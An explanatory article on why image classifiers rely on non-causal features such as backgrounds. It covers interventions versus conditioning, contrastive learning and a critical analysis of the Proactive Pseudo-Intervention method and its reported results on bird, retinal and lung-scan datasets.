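# Causal interventions and contrastive learning against non-causal features in image classifiers

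## Why image classifiers rely on non-causal features, and what an intervention is

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label to a picture, such as the species of a bird or the presence of pneumonia on a chest X-ray. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks. Training adjusts a network's internal weights until its outputs match the labels people have given to a large set of example pictures, and the network then has to label new pictures. But a network can match the example labels by using features that have little to do with the object the label names. Some training methods try to prevent this by altering images, or generating new ones, and having the network compare them with the originals.

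*Proactive Pseudo-Intervention* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with two species of bird. Species A mostly rests on rocks, and species B mostly keeps to bulrushes. A bird's anatomy determines its species, but the rocks or bulrushes can fill much of a photo, and a network that has learned only to tell rocks from bulrushes will classify most of the training photos correctly.

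Ordinary training does little to prevent a network from relying on non-causal features. It minimises the average error on the training set (empirical risk minimisation), so a correct answer counts the same whether the network used the bird's bill or the background. If 95 of every 100 photographs show a bird in its usual habitat, a network that classifies by habitat alone gets those 95 right. The other five provide only a weak training signal for learning anatomy, and a large network can fit them by memorising them.

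A saliency map can reveal that a classifier relies on non-causal features. It scores each pixel by its contribution to the model's prediction. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the products, so each pixel's contribution is its product. A deep network passes the pixels through many layers, so researchers need a rule for tracing the final score back through them, and different rules give different maps of the same network. Using one such rule, layer-wise relevance propagation, Wang and colleagues found that an ordinarily trained classifier relied heavily on the rocks and bulrushes. The map shows only which parts of the picture contributed to a prediction, so the viewer has to judge whether those parts should count.

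### Shortcuts, and how to test for them

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) groups failures of this kind under the name "shortcut learning". It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. Many of its examples were already known, such as networks that recognise cows on grass but miss them on a beach, and a network that labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. The paper added the claim that these failures are symptoms of a single problem.

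Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In every training picture, the star was at the top right or bottom left, and the moon at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between shape and position, because it had learned the positions. At least three features could separate the stars from the moons in the training pictures: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Most people would pick shape, but nothing in the training set favours that choice, and the researchers state that no network could infer it from those data. They add that a convolutional network could not have learned to rely on position here, because it applies the same filters everywhere in the image. The preference for shape can therefore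 come from the network's design, provided the designer already knows that position is irrelevant.

Geirhos and colleagues attribute networks' preference for the easy rule to the standard classification loss, which encourages a network to stop learning once it has a simple predictor, and to the usual optimisation methods, which favour simple functions. Collecting more pictures does not reliably help, because if cows stand on grass in most of a thousand photographs, they probably stand on grass in most of a million.

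A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it is later applied to. A test set held back at random from the same collection has no such shift, so the habitat rule works on it too.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds, a data set in which the experimenter controls the shift, by pasting birds cut from photographs onto backgrounds of water or land. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. Under ordinary training, a standard network reached 97.3% average test accuracy but only 60.0% worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of label and non-causal feature (here, bird and background) where the network does worst. Random guessing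 would get 50%. The average is high despite this failure because it weights the four groups by their frequency in the training set, where birds on mismatched backgrounds are rare.

That 60.0% depends a lot on how ordinary training is run. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped after one pass through the data, ordinary training scored 6.7% on its worst group. With a strong penalty on large weights, it scored 21.3%. Average accuracy stayed above 93% in both cases. How much a new method appears to improve on ordinary training therefore depends on which of these results it is compared with. Measuring worst-group accuracy also requires someone to define the groups. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that a moderate change in the mix of species within the minority group of Waterbirds notably lowered worst-group accuracy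 for most of the methods it compared.

Medical papers often report AUC instead, which is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. If two patients with pneumonia score 0.9 and 0.4, and two without it score 0.6 and 0.1, the model orders three of the four possible pairs correctly, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average. Like average accuracy, AUC can be high because the model relies on non-causal features. Geirhos and colleagues cite a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan. It predicted pneumonia reasonably well by using the hospital's pneumonia rate, without learning much about the disease.

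### What "causal" means here

In this literature, a causal feature is an image feature that would change the correct label if it were changed. A non-causal feature is correlated with the label in the training data, but it could change without changing the correct label. For example, when the label is a bird's species, replacing the bird's anatomy with that of another species changes the correct label, but moving the bird into reeds does not.

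A "causal feature" is one that determines the label, roughly what a competent labeller would go by. The term is easy to misread, especially in medicine. A white patch in the lung on an X-ray is a causal feature for the label "pneumonia", even though the disease caused the patch. Pearl, in *Causal inference in statistics*, draws his arrow from disease to symptom, as a physician would. Wang and colleagues say that work on causal representations is not held to the rigour of causal inference, because it aims to produce a robust model rather than an accurate estimate of an effect.

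### Intervening and conditioning

The idea of an intervention comes from causal inference. To intervene is to set one variable to a chosen value while leaving the rest of the process that produces the data unchanged. Pearl writes this as do(x) and defines it as an operation on a model in which each variable is described by an equation. The operation replaces the equation for X with X = x, where x is a constant, and leaves every other equation as it was.

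Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, use ice cream sales to explain how intervening differs from the conditioning used in ordinary statistics. Ice cream sales and violent crime rise together because both rise in hot weather. Days with low sales therefore have less crime, but shutting every ice cream shop would not reduce crime. Selecting the days with low sales is conditioning, written P(Y|x), and shutting the shops is intervening, written P(Y|do(x)).

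For the birds, let x be what the photograph shows of the animal itself, z the habitat and Y the species. A model that learns associations estimates the ordinary conditional:

$$P(Y|x) = \sum_z P(Y|x,z)\,P(z|x)$$

The interventional quantity is almost the same:

$$P(Y|do(x)) = \sum_z P(Y|x,z)\,P(z)$$

The two formulas differ only in the last factor. The conditional formula weights each habitat by how often it accompanies birds that look like this one, while the interventional formula weights it by how common it is overall. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell derive the interventional formula from the fact that fixing x changes neither how common each z is nor how Y responds to x and z together. Fixing x removes the influence of z on x, so the share of rocks among pictures with x is then the same as the share among all pictures.

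Suppose the bird is distant and half hidden, so that x leaves some doubt. Among such birds on rocks, 90% are of species A, so P(A|x, rocks) = 0.9. Among such birds in reeds, P(A|x, reeds) = 0.3. Half of all the pictures show rocks, P(rocks) = 0.5, but birds that look like x turn up on rocks nine times in ten, P(rocks|x) = 0.9. Then:

$$P(A|x) = 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.84$$

$$P(A|do(x)) = 0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.60$$

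The 0.84 is the right forecast as long as new photographs come from the same places. Suppose a new collection shows birds like x mostly in reeds, with P(rocks|x) = 0.1 and the other numbers unchanged. The conditional drops to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.36, and a model that learned 0.84 is badly wrong. The interventional figure is still 0.60, though this too rests on an assumption, that P(Y|x,z) and P(z) carry over to the new collection. If x showed the bird perfectly, the species would follow from x alone, both values of P(A|x,z) would be equal, and the two formulas would agree. Habitat leads to errors when the view of the bird is poor or the network has failed to learn to recognize the bird.

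The choice of formula can reverse a conclusion. In a drug example from Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, the pooled figures for 700 patients make the drug look harmful. But the interventional formula, with z as the patient's sex, gives a higher recovery rate with the drug (0.832) than without it (0.782).

Using the formula requires recorded values of z. *Chest X-ray Image Classification* (2023), which applies it to radiographs, explicitly assumes that one can observe the disturbing factors and sort the images by them. Images and labels alone are not enough because, as *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes in its supplement, the joint distribution of x and Y does not determine P(Y|do(x)) without extra structure.

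The formula also requires every x to occur with every z. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell rewrite it in a form that divides by P(x|z), and if birds that look like x never appear among reeds, the divisor is zero and P(A|x, reeds) cannot be estimated. And z must be a suitable variable to adjust for. In the drug example, adjusting for a patient's sex is correct, but adjusting for a blood pressure that the drug has changed gives a wrong answer. Telling whether a variable is suitable requires knowing how the data came about.

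The direct remedy would be to photograph A-birds among reeds. Wang and colleagues say that real interventional studies are often infeasible because of cost and ethics. Their method, Proactive Pseudo-Intervention, instead uses pseudo-interventions, which are edits made to existing images during training in place of a real intervention on the scene.

### Contrastive learning, and what the pairs leave out

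Many of the methods use contrastive learning to train on the edited images. Contrastive learning trains a network to produce similar representations for some pairs of images (positive pairs) and dissimilar representations for others (negative pairs). A representation is the list of numbers that the network computes from an image before the final labelling step.

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced the version called SimCLR, which *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) still treats as a central reference point. SimCLR needs no labels. It takes N images and alters each one twice at random, by cropping, distorting the colours and blurring, which yields 2N views. Two views of one image form a positive pair, and for that pair the other 2(N − 1) views serve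 as negatives. The network turns each view into a representation, and a small extra network turns the representation into a vector v. The loss for a positive pair (i, j) is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(v_i,v_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(v_i,v_k)/\tau)}$$

Here sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The temperature τ controls how sharply the loss changes with differences in similarity. The loss is low when view i is much more similar to its partner j than to everything else in the batch.

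A worked example needs only four pictures: bird species A on rocks, B on rocks, A among reeds and B among reeds. The last three have similarities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0 to the first, so the network has evidently encoded habitat more than anatomy. With τ = 0.5, the exponentials are 4.95, 1.49 and 1, which add up to 7.44. If the two pictures on rocks are the positive pair, the loss is −log(4.95/7.44) = 0.41. If the two pictures of A are the positive pair, the loss is −log(1.49/7.44) = 1.61. Training on the first pair will strengthen the network's reliance on habitat, whereas training on the second will push the two pictures of A together, which is possible only if the network gives habitat less weight.

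SimCLR's own pairs do neither, because two views of one photograph usually share the bird and the rocks, and the network can match them by either. Chen and colleagues found a similar shortcut in colour. Crops of one photograph tend to have similar colours, so a colour histogram is enough to tell which crops belong together. They conjecture that networks exploit this, and their measurements are consistent with the conjecture. They measured the quality of the network's representations by the accuracy of a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the representations while the network is frozen. Raising the colour distortion from one-eighth strength to full strength increased the probe's accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2%, but reduced the accuracy of a network trained on labels from 77.0% to 75.7%. Distorting the colours trains the network to disregard colour, so whoever chooses the distortion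 has to know that colour doesn't matter for the task. That would be false if the task were to distinguish two birds that differ in plumage.

*What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2020) tested how the choice of positive pairs affects what a network learns. Its images show a handwritten digit moving across a background photograph, and the experiment varied what the two images in a pair shared. When pairs shared only the digit, a linear probe got 16.8% of the digits wrong and 88.6% of the backgrounds, close to the 90% error of guessing among ten classes. When pairs shared only the background, the error was 88.6% for digits and 51.7% for backgrounds. When pairs shared both, which is the case most relevant to the birds, the digit error was 88.2%, so the network kept almost nothing of the digit even though it could have used both. These images are synthetic,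 and a background may not displace a real bird so completely in what the network learns, but a pair that shares the habitat gives no protection against reliance on it.

Tian and colleagues conclude that the best pairs share everything relevant to the label and nothing else. *Rethinking Positive Pairs in Contrastive Learning* (2024) allows arbitrary pairs as positives, even from different classes, as long as they carry discriminative information. In medical imaging, Roschewitz, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning*, object that generic alterations do not always resemble real differences between scanners. Tian and colleagues' rule seems right, but it assumes someone knows what is relevant. When Tian and colleagues had a program learn how to form the pairs without any labels, the results varied widely from run to run.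 Adding 5,000 labelled images made the results more consistent and raised accuracy from 82.4% to 86.0% on ordinary RGB images. Labels would not help with the birds, however, if habitat predicts species perfectly, because habitat would then be as relevant to the label as the bill is.

In that extreme case, every A in the training set sits on rocks and every B among reeds. A rule based on anatomy and a rule based on habitat therefore give the same answer on every training picture, and the interventional formula requires probabilities of combinations that never occur. Real datasets usually contain some exceptions, which help. Sagawa and colleagues raised the worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 86.0% by minimising the error of the worst group and stopping training early. But their procedure needs a group label for every training picture, so a person must already have identified the background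 as a potential problem. When habitat and species always coincide, the training data cannot show whether anatomy or habitat matters, so any method that claims to remove non-causal features must get that information from another source.

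## How Proactive Pseudo-Intervention trains a classifier

Proactive Pseudo-Intervention (PPI) uses the classifier itself to identify which features matter. Wang and colleagues' program finds the pixels that contributed most to the network's answer, deletes them, and trains the network to stop giving that answer without them. PPI adds no weights or second network, so programmers can add it to almost any image classifier. It also needs no data beyond the images and their labels.

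### One training step

Take a photograph of bird species A on rocks. The step begins like ordinary training, with a score for each species and a classification loss. The program then traces the score for A back to the pixels, which gives a saliency map s(x) with one number per pixel. From the map it computes a mask T, a fraction between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and it removes that fraction of the pixel's value:

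$$x^* = x - T(s(x)) \odot x, \qquad T(s) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\omega(s-\sigma))}$$

The sign ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Wang and colleagues set the threshold σ to 0.25 and the scale ω to 100, so the mask switches almost abruptly. A pixel with saliency 0.20 has the exponent −100 × (0.20 − 0.25) = 5, so its mask value is 1/(1 + e⁵), about 0.007, and it keeps 99.3% of its value. At a saliency of 0.30, the exponent is −5 and the mask value is about 0.993, which reduces the pixel to nearly zero. A pixel exactly at the threshold loses half its value.

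The network then classifies the masked picture x*, and an extra loss penalises it if it still predicts A. Finally, the optimiser adjusts the weights to reduce all the losses together.

Because the mask is a smooth function, a change in the weights can reduce the extra loss in two ways. It can lower the score for A on the masked picture, or it can move the mask so that it deletes more of the evidence for A. The second way works only for pixels close to the threshold. The slope of T is ωT(1 − T), which is 25 at a saliency of 0.25, about 0.66 at 0.20, and 0.00003 at 0.10, so there is almost no push towards masking a pixel far below the threshold.

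Li, Wu and colleagues (2018) had already used the same two formulas for the mask in *Tell Me Where to Look*, and they also trained a network to stop predicting the label when given its own masked picture. But they wanted the opposite kind of map from PPI. A classifier's map often covers only the most distinctive part of an object, and they needed it to cover the whole object so they could outline it. The loss is high if the network can still recognise a dog from any part outside the mask, so training spreads the map until it covers every part the network can use.

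### The four loss terms

The full loss in PPI is a weighted sum:

$$L = L_{cls} + w_1 L_{con} + w_2 L_{reg} + w_3 L_{ad}$$

L_cls is the usual classification loss on the unaltered picture. Without it a network could satisfy the masking loss by never recognising anything.

L_con, the negative contrast, is the loss on the masked image x*. It penalizes the network for still predicting the same class after the removal of the pixels that its own map marks as decisive. "Contrastive" has a looser meaning here than in SimCLR, because the method does not compare the representations of two images. It contrasts the original with the masked image only through the labels it assigns them, which are A for the original and "not A" for the masked image.

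For two classes, the natural way to express "not A" is to flip the label and use the ordinary loss, −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the network gives to A. Wang and colleagues instead negate the ordinary loss for A, which gives log p. Both losses fall as p falls, but their gradients differ. The slope of −log(1 − p) with respect to the score (logit) is p, so this loss pushes p down strongly when p is high and weakly when p is low. The slope of log p is 1 − p, which is only 0.1 at p = 0.9 but 0.99 at p = 0.01, so the push is weakest while the network still predicts A and strongest after it has stopped. Log p also has no lower limit, so an optimiser can go on reducing it indefinitely by moving p for the masked picture closer to zero.

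L_reg is the L1 norm of the saliency map, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. It discourages maps that cover the whole image, which would turn every picture into a blank from which no network could identify the label. The penalty for such a map is very large. In the experiments on CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, 10,000 points are about 6.6% of an image, so an image has about 150,000. If each point had a saliency above 0.25, the L1 norm would be at least 37,500, while guessing at random among the 200 species gives a classification loss of only 5.3.

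L_ad is the positive contrast, and it guards against a cheaper trick. Masking leaves dark holes in a picture, and a network could learn to answer "not A" whenever it sees holes. So the program also masks picture i with the map of some other picture j:

$$x'_i = x_i - T(s(x_j)) \odot x_i, \qquad i \neq j$$

This picture also has holes, but they are where the evidence was in the other picture, and it keeps its label A. The network can then no longer use the presence of holes to decide. This works only if the holes copied from the other picture mostly miss the evidence in this one. If the bird is in the middle of every photograph, masking with one bird's map also removes the next bird, and the two contrasts train the network to give opposite answers for nearly the same picture.

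Wang and colleagues chose the weights so that the terms are of similar size. They set w₂ = 0.1 and w₃ = 1 throughout, with w₁ = 1 for CUB and a set of retinal scans, and w₁ = 10 for LIDC, a set of lung scans. *From Labeled to Unlabeled Data* (Yang, 2023), a dissertation by one of the method's developers, adds that w₁ was also 1 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The weight for CUB changed during training. For that dataset, the program masked only the 1,000 most salient points, which made the negative contrast about 100 times smaller than the other terms, so the researchers multiplied it by 100 after the first 20 passes through the data.

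They also tried masks with other shapes. One soft mask sets the threshold for each image at the mean of its saliencies plus a multiple of their standard deviation. A hard mask completely deletes any point whose saliency exceeds k times the standard deviation. Values of k from 1 to 7 gave similar results, and the researchers chose 7. The box mask takes the points that pass the hard threshold and deletes a rectangle around their centre, extending 1.2 standard deviations of their positions in each direction. According to the appendix, such a box contains at least 90% of the points, but that depends on how they are distributed. If they are normally distributed, only about 77% fall within 1.2 standard deviations along any one axis. The box also deletes everything between the salient points, whether or not the network used it. The choice of mask made little difference on the lung scans, where AUCs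 ranged from 0.931 to 0.941.

### Weight Back Propagation

Each training step needs a new saliency map, so the map must be quick to compute. Some methods find a map by repeatedly covering parts of an image and measuring the score, which is too slow to do throughout training. Wang and colleagues introduce a faster method, Weight Back Propagation (WBP), which reduces the network to a single table of weights connecting each pixel directly to each class score. The table is valid only for the current image. A pixel's saliency for a class is its weight for that class times the pixel's value, as in a linear classifier.

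WBP builds the table backwards, from the scores to the pixels, with one rule for each type of layer:

$$\tilde{W}^{l} = G(\tilde{W}^{l+1}, g_l), \qquad \tilde{W}^{L} = 1$$

Here g_l is the operation that layer l performs, and G is the rule for passing the weights back through it. A small network illustrates the rules. It has two input pixels, a bill pixel with value 1 and a rock pixel with value 2, and three hidden units. Each unit computes a weighted sum and then applies a ReLU, an activation function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

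| Hidden unit | Weighted sum | After the ReLU | Weight in the score for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bill + rock = 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 × bill − 3 × rock = −4 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 × bill = 3 | 3 | −1 |

The score for A is 2 × 3 + 5 × 0 − 1 × 3 = 3. WBP works backwards from the output weights (2, 5, −1). At the ReLU it keeps the weights of active units and sets the others to zero, which leaves (2, 0, −1). It then multiplies these by the first layer's weights and sums the results for each pixel. The bill pixel gets 2 × 1 − 1 × 3 = −1, and the rock pixel gets 2 × 1 = 2. Multiplying these by the pixel values gives saliencies of −1 for the bill and 4 for the rock, which add up to the score of 3. In this network the rock raises the score for species A and the bill lowers it slightly.

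The other layers follow the same pattern. WBP passes the weights back through a convolution by convolving them with the flipped filter. For batch normalisation, it multiplies the weights by the same scale factor that the layer applies to its inputs. If a pooling layer keeps the largest of several values, WBP assigns the weight to that value's position, and if the layer averages the values, WBP divides the weight among their positions.

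Anyone who has trained a neural network will recognise these rules, because they are the rules for computing a gradient, which tells how fast a score changes as each pixel changes. Write the small network as

$$f(x) = W_2\, D\, W_1\, x$$

where W₁ and W₂ hold the weights of the two layers, and D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each silent one. WBP starts with W₂, multiplies by D at the ReLU and by W₁ at the first layer, and arrives at W₂DW₁. Now change a pixel by an amount too small to switch any unit on or off. D stays the same, f is linear in x, and its derivative is W₂DW₁. The WBP saliency of pixel k for class m is therefore

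$$s_m(x)_k = [W_2 D W_1]_{mk}\, x_k = \frac{\partial f_m}{\partial x_k}\, x_k$$

that is, the gradient times the input. The example agrees: raising the bill pixel from 1 to 1.1 lowers the score from 3 to 2.9, a slope of −1. More layers only lengthen the product. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) writes the gradient of a ReLU network of any depth as this kind of product, with a matrix of zeros and ones for each ReLU, and points out that convolutions fit the formula because they can be expressed as matrix multiplication. Constants added inside the layers (biases) change neither result, since WBP omits them and they drop out of a derivative. With biases, though, the saliencies no longer add up to the score, because the biases supply part of it.

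Wang and colleagues present WBP as a new method and compare it with gradient maps and with layer-wise relevance propagation, which they used to show that an ordinary classifier relied on rocks and bulrushes. WBP differs from a plain gradient, which lacks the multiplication by the pixel value. However, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) showed in *Not Just A Black Box* that the basic form of layer-wise relevance propagation reduces to the gradient times the input in networks of ReLUs and similar units, provided that it takes biases into account. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) gives the same result for networks whose only activations are ReLUs.

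The small network illustrates the proof. Relevance propagation starts with the score, 3, and passes it down in proportion to what each unit contributed. Unit 1 contributed 6 and unit 3 contributed −3, so they receive those amounts. Unit 1 got a third of its input from the bill and two thirds from the rock, so it passes 2 to the bill and 4 to the rock. Unit 3 passes its −3 to the bill. The totals are −1 for the bill and 4 for the rock, the same as with WBP. In general, the rule for one layer multiplies by a unit's activation and the rule for the layer below divides by it, so the activations cancel, leaving the product of the weights and the pixel value.

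So WBP and basic relevance propagation should produce the same map on a ReLU network. Yet the preprint reports clearly better localisation for WBP on VGG11, a network of convolutions, ReLUs and pooling layers. If the figures are right, the difference presumably comes from the programming, such as how each program handled biases or combined the colour channels. Some variants of relevance propagation do differ from WBP as methods, because they treat positive and negative contributions differently. According to the preprint's own appendix, the basic version performs much like gradient methods.

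WBP differs from the gradient only at smoothly curved activation functions, where it uses the ratio of output to input instead of the slope. According to *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), the same substitution is the only difference between basic relevance propagation and the gradient's chain rule. At these activations, WBP therefore stops matching the gradient but still matches relevance propagation. Yang more modestly describes WBP as a good compromise between map quality and computation time, which seems fair and is sufficient for PPI.

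A map of this kind describes how the network responds to very small changes, but the mask makes a large one, so the map can be wrong about the effect of masking. In the small network, the map gives the rock pixel 4 points, so deleting the rock should lower the score for A from 3 to −1. But with the rock at zero, unit 2 has the weighted sum 2 and switches on, and the score rises to 2 × 1 + 5 × 2 − 3 = 9. Shrikumar and colleagues criticise gradient methods for this weakness, since an inactive unit has a gradient of zero even though its inactivity can carry information. PPI has some protection, because it runs the masked picture through the network and penalises the high score. The negative contrast therefore trains the network so that its maps predict what happens when the marked pixels are removed. This is useful, but it concerns the agreement between the map and the network, and a network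 that classifies by rocks can have it too.

### Whether masking can expose a non-causal feature

We can return to the extreme case in which rocks accompany every A and reeds every B, and compare a network that uses only the habitat with one that uses only the bird.

The habitat network classifies every training picture correctly, so L_cls is low. For a picture of A, its map marks the rocks. Deleting them removes the only evidence the network uses, so it no longer classifies the picture as A, and L_con is low. The map is zero everywhere outside the habitat, including on the bird, so it contains nothing superfluous for L_reg to penalise. When the program uses a map from another picture, some of the deleted regions fall outside the rocks. Enough rock remains for the network to classify the picture correctly, so L_ad is low. The same reasoning applies to the bird network, with "bird" in place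 of "rocks", because it doesn't depend on which feature determines the species.

Wang and colleagues argue that masking should tell the two apart. If a prediction rests on non-causal features, the map marks those features, and deleting them leaves the bird in place. The correct label is still A, so they expect the network to predict A, and the negative contrast penalises that prediction. A person would still label the bird A without the rocks, but a network that has learned only rocks has no basis for predicting A from the masked picture. Because the loss depends on the network's prediction, the argument holds only for a network that can also recognise the bird.

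A real intervention would not have this gap, because an experimenter who removes the rocks then looks at the bird and records its species. PPI edits the picture and assigns the label "not A" in the same step, without anyone checking the result. The label is correct only if the deleted pixels were the causal ones, which is what the procedure was supposed to find out. PPI also does not estimate P(Y|do(x)), the quantity the preprint uses to introduce the method, because it has no record of the habitats. The abstract of the version that Wang and colleagues published in 2025 describes the saliency module as "pre-informed", where the preprint had "causally informed". Yang's dissertation makes the same change and keeps the losses unchanged.

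*MaskTune* (2022) also masks the features that a trained network finds most discriminative, but it keeps the object's original label, so that the network has to find further features to recognise it. This label is right if the mask covers the rocks, but PPI's is right if the mask covers the bird, because the bird is then no longer visible. On a biased version of the MNIST handwritten digits, MaskTune reached 98.3% accuracy, against 59.1% for masking at random. Its developers accept that it sometimes masks causal features. If a cow's head is hidden, they say, the network can learn the texture of the skin and will end up using both the head and the skin. A wrong label does more harm in PPI, because it trains the network to reject a picture in which the real evidence is still visible.

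Most networks will use both features to some extent. To see how PPI affects them, let the score for A be z = a × bird + r × rocks, with both features equal to 1 in a picture of A, and let the probability of A be 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The network starts out relying more on rocks, with a = 1 and r = 2. The saliencies of the bird and the rocks are then 1 and 2, so a mask with a threshold of 1.5 deletes only the rocks.

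On the original picture, z is 3 and the probability of A is 0.953, so the classification loss pushes both weights up with a force of 1 − 0.953 = 0.047. On the masked picture, z is 1 and the probability is 0.731, so the negative contrast pushes a down with a force of 1 − 0.731 = 0.269. It doesn't affect r because the rocks are absent. Together the two terms lower a with a force of 0.222 and raise r with a force of 0.047, so the network learns to rely less on the bird and more on the rocks. The network could also have raised the bird's saliency until the mask covered it, but the saliency is 0.5 away from the threshold, and the threshold is so sharp that the mask's slope at that distance is practically zero. A hard mask has no slope to follow. Since log p has no lower bound, further steps would push a below zero, and the bird's anatomy would then count against species A.

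The remaining terms do not change this direction. The L1 penalty pulls both weights down equally. The positive contrast pushes both up equally if the borrowed holes miss both features. If the borrowed holes cover the rocks, for instance because rocks fill the bottom of every photograph, the positive contrast presents the same rockless bird with the label A. When the two contrasts are weighted equally, the positive one then cancels the negative one exactly, so together they do not lower the bird's weight. At w₁ = 10, it would cancel only a tenth of the negative contrast.

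If the starting weights are swapped, so that a = 2 and r = 1, the same arithmetic removes the rocks. In this toy model, PPI strengthens whichever feature the network already relied on more. It would help a network that mostly recognises birds and harm one that mostly recognises habitats. A real network has millions of weights and may not behave so neatly, but nothing in the losses would reverse the effect when the stronger feature is the wrong one. Exceptions in the training set, such as an A among reeds, would push a back up, but through the classification loss, which ordinary training also has.

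### How sparsity decides between features

Where the labels cannot separate two features, PPI's remaining preference is for sparse maps, which concentrate on few pixels. Wang and colleagues intend the L1 penalty to supply this preference. The penalty rules out a map that covers everything, but it distinguishes poorly between a small feature and a large one. In a ReLU network without biases, the saliencies add up to the score, so if they are all positive, their L1 norm equals the score however many pixels share it. Six bill pixels at 0.5 each and a hundred rock pixels at 0.03 each both give a score of 3 and an L1 norm of 3. The penalty is higher only when positive and negative contributions cancel, as in the small network above, where the saliencies −1 and 4 have an L1 norm of 5 and a sum of 3.

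The mask's threshold distinguishes the two cases. The six bill pixels each contribute well over 0.25, so the mask deletes them and the network no longer predicts A. The hundred rock pixels each contribute far less than 0.25, so the mask deletes nothing, the network still predicts A, and the negative contrast is high. To lower it, the network has to base its prediction on a few pixels with large contributions. If all the contributions are positive and the score is 10, at most 40 pixels can exceed 0.25, unless the program rescales the map first.

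The other masks have a similar effect. In the CUB experiments, the mask removed the top 1,000 points, about 0.7% of the image, and the network was trained to stop predicting the label without them. Removing so few points would leave rocks that fill half a photograph largely intact. For the hard mask with k = 7, if saliency is uniform over a patch covering a fraction f of the image and zero elsewhere, the patch's saliency exceeds seven standard deviations only when f(1 − f) is below 1/49. This means the patch must cover less than about 2% of the image or more than about 98%.

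This preference for using few pixels may well help with classifying wild birds. A bill or an eye-ring usually takes up less of the image than the habitat does, so a network that must decide on few pixels has some reason to rely on the bird. But it can also rely on a distinctive patch of lichen on the rocks, which is just as compact.

Li and colleagues saw the problem with boats, which nearly always appear with water. If the two always occur together, they write, training "has no incentive to focus attention only on the foreground class". They report that their version without outside guidance already generalised somewhat better, but to direct the network to the boat, they added a loss that compares its attention map with outlines or boxes drawn by people. In their segmentation experiments, they used these for as little as 1 to 10% of the labels.

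In medical images, the preference for compact features can favour a non-causal feature. Pneumonia may appear as a diffuse haze over much of a lung, but the pneumonia classifier in Geirhos and colleagues' review recognised the hospital from a metal token, which is small, bright and sharply bounded. Masking a few hundred pixels can remove the token completely, and the prediction with it. PPI's losses therefore favour a network that relies on the token over one that relies on the haze.

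## What the Proactive Pseudo-Intervention experiments show

PPI's losses don't distinguish causal from non-causal features, so experiments are needed to show which the method strengthens. Wang and colleagues trained networks with and without PPI on bird photographs, retinal scans and lung scans, and Yang adds results for CIFAR-10. Except for a comparison across four eye centres, these experiments used test images from the same source as the training images.

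### Results on pictures from the same source

Yang reports results for PPI with four kinds of saliency map. One of them, Grad-CAM, is a coarse map built from the activations of a convolutional layer.

| Training | CUB birds (accuracy) | CIFAR-10 (accuracy) | Retinal scans (AUC) | Lung scans (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.662 | 0.881 | 0.877 | 0.921 |
| PPI with gradient map | 0.673 | 0.885 | 0.890 | 0.930 |
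| PPI with relevance propagation | 0.680 | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.931 |
| PPI with Grad-CAM | 0.683 | 0.895 | 0.908 | 0.933 |
| PPI with WBP | 0.696 | 0.901 | 0.925 | 0.935 |
| PPI with WBP, box mask | – | – | 0.937 | 0.941 |

PPI did better than ordinary training with every map and on every data set, and the four maps rank in the same order each time, with WBP first. Chance would rarely produce such a regular pattern. But WBP's lead over basic relevance propagation is odd, because the two should give the same map on a ReLU network such as VGG11. On the bird data set they differ by 1.6 points, almost half of the full gain of 3.4. Unless the researchers used a variant of relevance propagation, part of the gain seems to depend on programming details that they do not describe.

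CUB has 11,788 photographs. Wang and colleagues trained VGG11 on 8,190 of them, used 2,311 for validation and measured accuracy on 1,227. The rise in accuracy from 0.662 to 0.696 amounts to about 42 more test birds classified correctly. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points (√(0.662 × 0.338 / 1,227) = 0.0135). If the two networks had been tested on separate sets of this size, the difference of 3.4 points would have a standard error of 1.9 points and would fall just short of the usual threshold for significance.

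But both networks classified the same pictures and tend to get the same hard ones wrong, which makes the comparison more precise. The gain passes the threshold if there are fewer than about 460 pictures that one network got right and the other got wrong. Two networks with unrelated errors would produce about 540 such pictures, and networks with the same design and training pictures should produce considerably fewer. So the gain probably isn't due to which birds happened to be in the test set. It could still be partly due to random starting weights, which also affect a network's accuracy, because the researchers give only one accuracy for each method. On CIFAR-10 the gain is 2.0 points. If Yang used the standard test set of 10,000 pictures, each accuracy has a standard error of only about 0.3 points.

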